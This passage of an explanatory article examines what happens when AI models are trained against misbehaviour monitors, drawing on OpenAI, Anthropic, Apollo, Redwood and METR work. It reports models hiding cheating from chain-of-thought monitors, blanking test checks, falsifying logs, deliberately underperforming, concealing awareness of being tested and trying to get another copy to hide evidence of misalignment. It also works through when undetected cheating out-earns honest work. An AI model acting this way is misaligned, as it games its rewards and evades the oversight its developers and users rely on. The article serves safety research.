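|---|---|---|---|
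| All candidates | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Models that pass | 500 | 50 | 9% |

The developer is much better off. But if the same monitor examines the 550 remaining models and gives the same verdicts, it catches none of the 50 that misbehave, so its recall falls from 90% to zero even though neither the monitor nor the models have changed. A developer who relied on it would estimate that 0% of the remaining models misbehave, when 9% do.

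How much this matters depends on why the monitor missed those 50. If its mistakes were random, a second run would catch about 45 of them and leave 5 among 505 models, or 1%. If it missed them because it reads only final messages and these models write convincing ones, running it again won't help, but a monitor that uses different evidence could. If that second monitor caught 60% of the 50, the misbehaving share would fall to 20 in 520, or just under 4%.

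### When the model can adapt

Gradient training changes a model in small steps that make well-rewarded behaviour more likely, so the model can adapt to the monitor. Selecting between models does not change the models themselves.

Matt MacDermott compares the two in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. In his example, 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what the developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The developer tries one idea after another and discards every model that fails. Out of 1,000 models, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned ones would pass, so the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned.

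The developer could instead penalise the model during training for failing the test. If the test is easy to circumvent, MacDermott thinks the chance of an aligned model would probably stay at 10%, because training would make detectable misalignment undetectable. That figure is his judgement about how training would go, whereas the 50% follows from the numbers.

The coding agent's rewards show why he might be right. Suppose the agent earns

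reward = T − λ × M

where T is 1 if the tests appear to pass and 0 otherwise, M is 1 if the monitor flags the session and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty, here 2. If honest repairs succeed 30% of the time and the monitor never flags them, honest work earns 0.3 on average. Skipping a test in a way that the monitor always flags earns −1. Skipping it in a way that the monitor never flags earns 1, more than three times as much as honest work. Training will favour the hidden method if the agent ever tries it.

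Cheating that the monitor catches a share r of the time earns 1 − λr on average. If p is the success rate of honest repairs, cheating pays less than honest work when

λ × r > 1 − p

With these numbers, r only has to exceed 35%, so training against a monitor that misses a random 10% of every kind of cheating would discourage all of it. If the monitor instead caught most kinds every time but always missed one, training would encourage that one, even if overall recall was still 90%.

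Selection avoids this danger but can require repeated training. In MacDermott's example, only 18% of models pass, so the developer would need between five and six complete training runs on average to get one that passes. The example also assumes that each idea works or fails independently, but a reader replied that most of them might work or fail together. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely as the others to pass, selection raises the chance of getting an aligned model to only about 2%.

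### Penalising bad thoughts

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues, describes the best-known experiment on training against a monitor. The researchers gave a reasoning model partly written programs and told it to make all the tests pass. GPT-4o, given a simple prompt, monitored the model's chain of thought, actions and final output.

The monitor was very good at catching attempts to subvert the tests. During training, the model discovered two ways of cheating that worked in nearly all its tasks, and it often wrote down what it was doing. In one case, it planned a function to make the test software skip every test, then added it. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught far fewer cases, and almost none that the first monitor missed.

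Baker and colleagues then lowered the model's reward during training whenever its chain of thought triggered the monitor. Compared with a model trained without the penalty, it cheated less and completed more tasks honestly. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. In one example, the model reasoned about several possible faults in the program in a confusing but apparently innocent way, then replaced the test's check with a line that did nothing.

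Both sides of the argument can use this result. The penalty improved the model's behaviour, but a developer who counted only the monitor's alerts would have concluded that cheating had almost disappeared. The monitor in this part of the experiment saw only the chain of thought, because the researchers wanted to study that in isolation. A monitor that also read the model's actions could have noticed the empty test, but it would have had more trouble with a subtle fault hidden in 10,000 lines of new code.

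The researchers also used the monitor's discoveries in a safer way. They repaired the faults in the tasks that made the two widespread methods of cheating possible, and cheating fell sharply. Such a repair removes the reward for a particular cheat whether or not the model writes about it. But the developer must first understand the cheat, and the repair does not prevent cheats that exploit a different fault.

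### Accidental training on the chain of thought

OpenAI has since had a policy against directly grading chains of thought when it trains reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The graders are supposed to score a model's work without seeing its reasoning. In 2026 OpenAI reported that a new automated system had found breaches of this policy in the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but not GPT-5.5. The company found no clear loss of monitorability, although it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

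Grading a small number of chains of thought evidently doesn't always do obvious damage, which limits what anyone should conclude from Baker's experiment. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI. Its reviewer notes that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also deliberately applied pressure to chains of thought in experiments. In all but one of them, this affected more samples than the accidents had in any released model, yet the properties it measured didn't change.

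The reviewer still worried about rare remarks. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. If the model had mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of those, and the grader had marked it down each time, only 15 attempts per million would have been affected. That is too few to show up in the averages, but the model might still have learned to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed such remarks at perhaps 3%. He judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident had added, though it wouldn't convince a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively.

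Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a larger accident at Anthropic, in which a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic judged that the errors it found while developing Mythos Preview posed no significant safety risk at that level of capability, but said the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

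Simple checks could catch many such errors. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one. An earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes, so a sample of the same size would have had at most a 1% chance of including one. Redwood Research suggests a test that could run on far more episodes, which changes only the chain of thought and checks whether the reward changes.

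Hiding the chain of thought from graders may not protect it completely, because training on a model's final answers can also affect its reasoning, and a new model may pick up habits from an older model whose outputs it learns from. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's, mainly for reasons other than the accidents. Anthropic's models sometimes do their thinking in the answer, which graders read, and may not distinguish strongly between reasoning and answer.

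OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats models' poor control over their reasoning as a safeguard, but this safeguard is weaker for GPT-6 Astra.

### Training models not to scheme

In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to train two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, not to deceive people, without penalising the models' thoughts. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how they taught the models to read a set of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles forbade covert actions, which the researchers defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. The principles also required the models to report violations and to refuse a task if they couldn't follow the rules.

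The researchers tested the models in more than 180 environments that differed from the training environments, and on conversations that resembled real use. In some of these conversations, ChatGPT might claim to have improved a user's code when it hadn't.

| | Before training | After training | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions by o3 | 13% | 0.4% | About 30 |
| Covert actions by o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | About 30 |
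| Deception in realistic conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% | About 2 |

OpenAI used a different method to measure deception in the realistic conversations, so the reduction factors aren't directly comparable. The model still deceived users in one in seven of these conversations. OpenAI doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller there, but suggests that the models' awareness of being tested may be one reason.

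The models' awareness of being tested rose after the training, and the researchers showed that this awareness affected behaviour. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being tested from a model's reasoning, and less common when they added such remarks. At least part of the improvement could therefore come from greater awareness of tests, but the announcement doesn't include an estimate of how much.

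Greater awareness of tests probably doesn't explain all of o3's improvement. Suppose the training made o3 more aware of tests but changed nothing else, so that it still acted covertly in at least 13% of runs in which it didn't recognise the test. Since 3% of 13% is about 0.4%, o3 would have to recognise the test in at least 97% of runs to get the overall rate down to 0.4%, which seems like a lot. But this rough calculation treats all the tests alike. If most covert actions came from a few of them, o3 would only need to recognise those few.

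The improvement was also fragile. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that covert actions increased again when the researchers trained a model further for performance alone. In another experiment, they gave a model the goal of sabotaging a hypothetical GPT-5, then applied the safety training. The sabotage stopped, but adversarial prompts could bring it back. Models sometimes misquoted the principles to justify breaking them, or quoted them correctly and acted covertly anyway.

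Later work found that test awareness can grow without any safety training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, examined the stage of o3's training that was meant only to improve its abilities. During this stage, the share of alignment tests that o3 identified as tests in its reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no alignment tests.

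Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" as a broader term for reasoning about how someone outside the scenario might reward, grade or oversee the model. They compared o3 near the end of that stage with the version OpenAI released, which had also received alignment training.

| Test | Reasoning included metagaming | Model misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it falsifies a log to hide values over a limit | 54.9%, then 2.7% | 95.2%, then 0.7% |
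| Whether it deliberately does badly when success has unwelcome consequences | 23.5%, then 54.5% | 1.7%, then 10.8% |

The first row looks like a great success, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether it was. The released model may have stopped falsifying logs for good reasons, or it may have kept reasoning about the grader without writing it down. The second row is easier to interpret because both the reasoning and the behaviour became visibly worse.

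### Which detectors to keep in reserve

The case for training on detectors is that it often works. *Steering RL Training* compares ways of preventing reward hacking in coding tasks. With a monitor that always classified attempts correctly, the trained models stopped hacking and wrote code at least as well as a model that had no opportunity to hack. Less accurate monitors also reduced hacking. Penalising flagged attempts reduced it more than screening, which leaves them out of the training data, but harmed the models' coding more when the monitor was inaccurate. This may be partly because the reward formula subtracts λ from an honest attempt's reward whenever the monitor flags it by mistake.

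A developer who never trained on its monitors' findings would also release models with faults it knew about. Leaving the coding agent's habit of skipping tests in place just to keep a monitor effective would hurt the agent's users more than it helped them.

A developer might keep some detectors out of training because it needs a way to check whether the training worked. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that some detectors are better used in training and others held in reserve, and that what a developer leaves out of training determines how well it can measure alignment. Suppose a developer trains on one monitor's verdicts but not on a second monitor's. Before training, each flags 10 sessions in 1,000. If both flag 1 in 1,000 afterwards, the model has probably improved. If the first flags 1 and the second still flags 9, the model has mostly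 learned to avoid detection by the first monitor.

The second monitor is useful only if it can catch misbehaviour that the first misses. Two monitors that read the same chain of thought could both fail if the model learns to leave evidence of misbehaviour out of it. A developer could test for this by planting a fault in a model, training the model against one monitor, and measuring how much worse the other monitors become at finding the fault when training hasn't removed it.

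Even a monitor whose verdicts are never used as a training signal loses some of its value each time the developer acts on them. A company that keeps adjusting its training until the alerts stop is selecting models that pass the monitor. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that developers turn misbehaviour caught in real use into new tests and then improve their models' scores on them. This could favour models that misbehave only when they correctly judge that nobody is watching. Such selection is much weaker than gradient training because it involves far fewer decisions, but its effects could add up over several generations of models.

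OpenAI and Anthropic now keep some detectors out of training. OpenAI tries to keep its graders from seeing the chain of thought. Diario TI reports that Anthropic doesn't train its models against the monitor that checks its training data for reward hacking. After the security incidents of 2026, Anthropic also added a new classifier to its higher-risk training environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company modified this classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

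### When fewer visible faults are a bad sign

METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated openly and often. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. Counting cheating as failure, METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about 11 hours. The estimate rose to more than 270 hours when cheating counted as success.

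METR found this partly reassuring. OpenAI had not trained against the chain of thought, had monitored internal use extensively, and had shared the incidents it found. These practices had revealed cheating and concealment, so METR thought they would probably also reveal something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. But METR said it could become more concerned about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because those models might have learned to evade detection. It had some reason to worry, since one incident at OpenAI involved attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment.

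Apollo Research had the same difficulty with one of its own measurements. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the lower rate might mean only that this awareness had become less visible.

A model may show fewer visible faults because it has improved or because it has become better at concealing them, and the drop alone doesn't show which. METR's remark is therefore not a reason to prefer a model that cheats. METR says that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't settle the question because the evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Its own access to GPT-5.6 Sol was limited, and OpenAI had the right to review the published account, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

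The same doubt applies to GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol but is harder to monitor. Network logs and careful checks of the finished code would be better evidence of whether Astra misbehaves less, because they don't depend on what the model writes about its actions.
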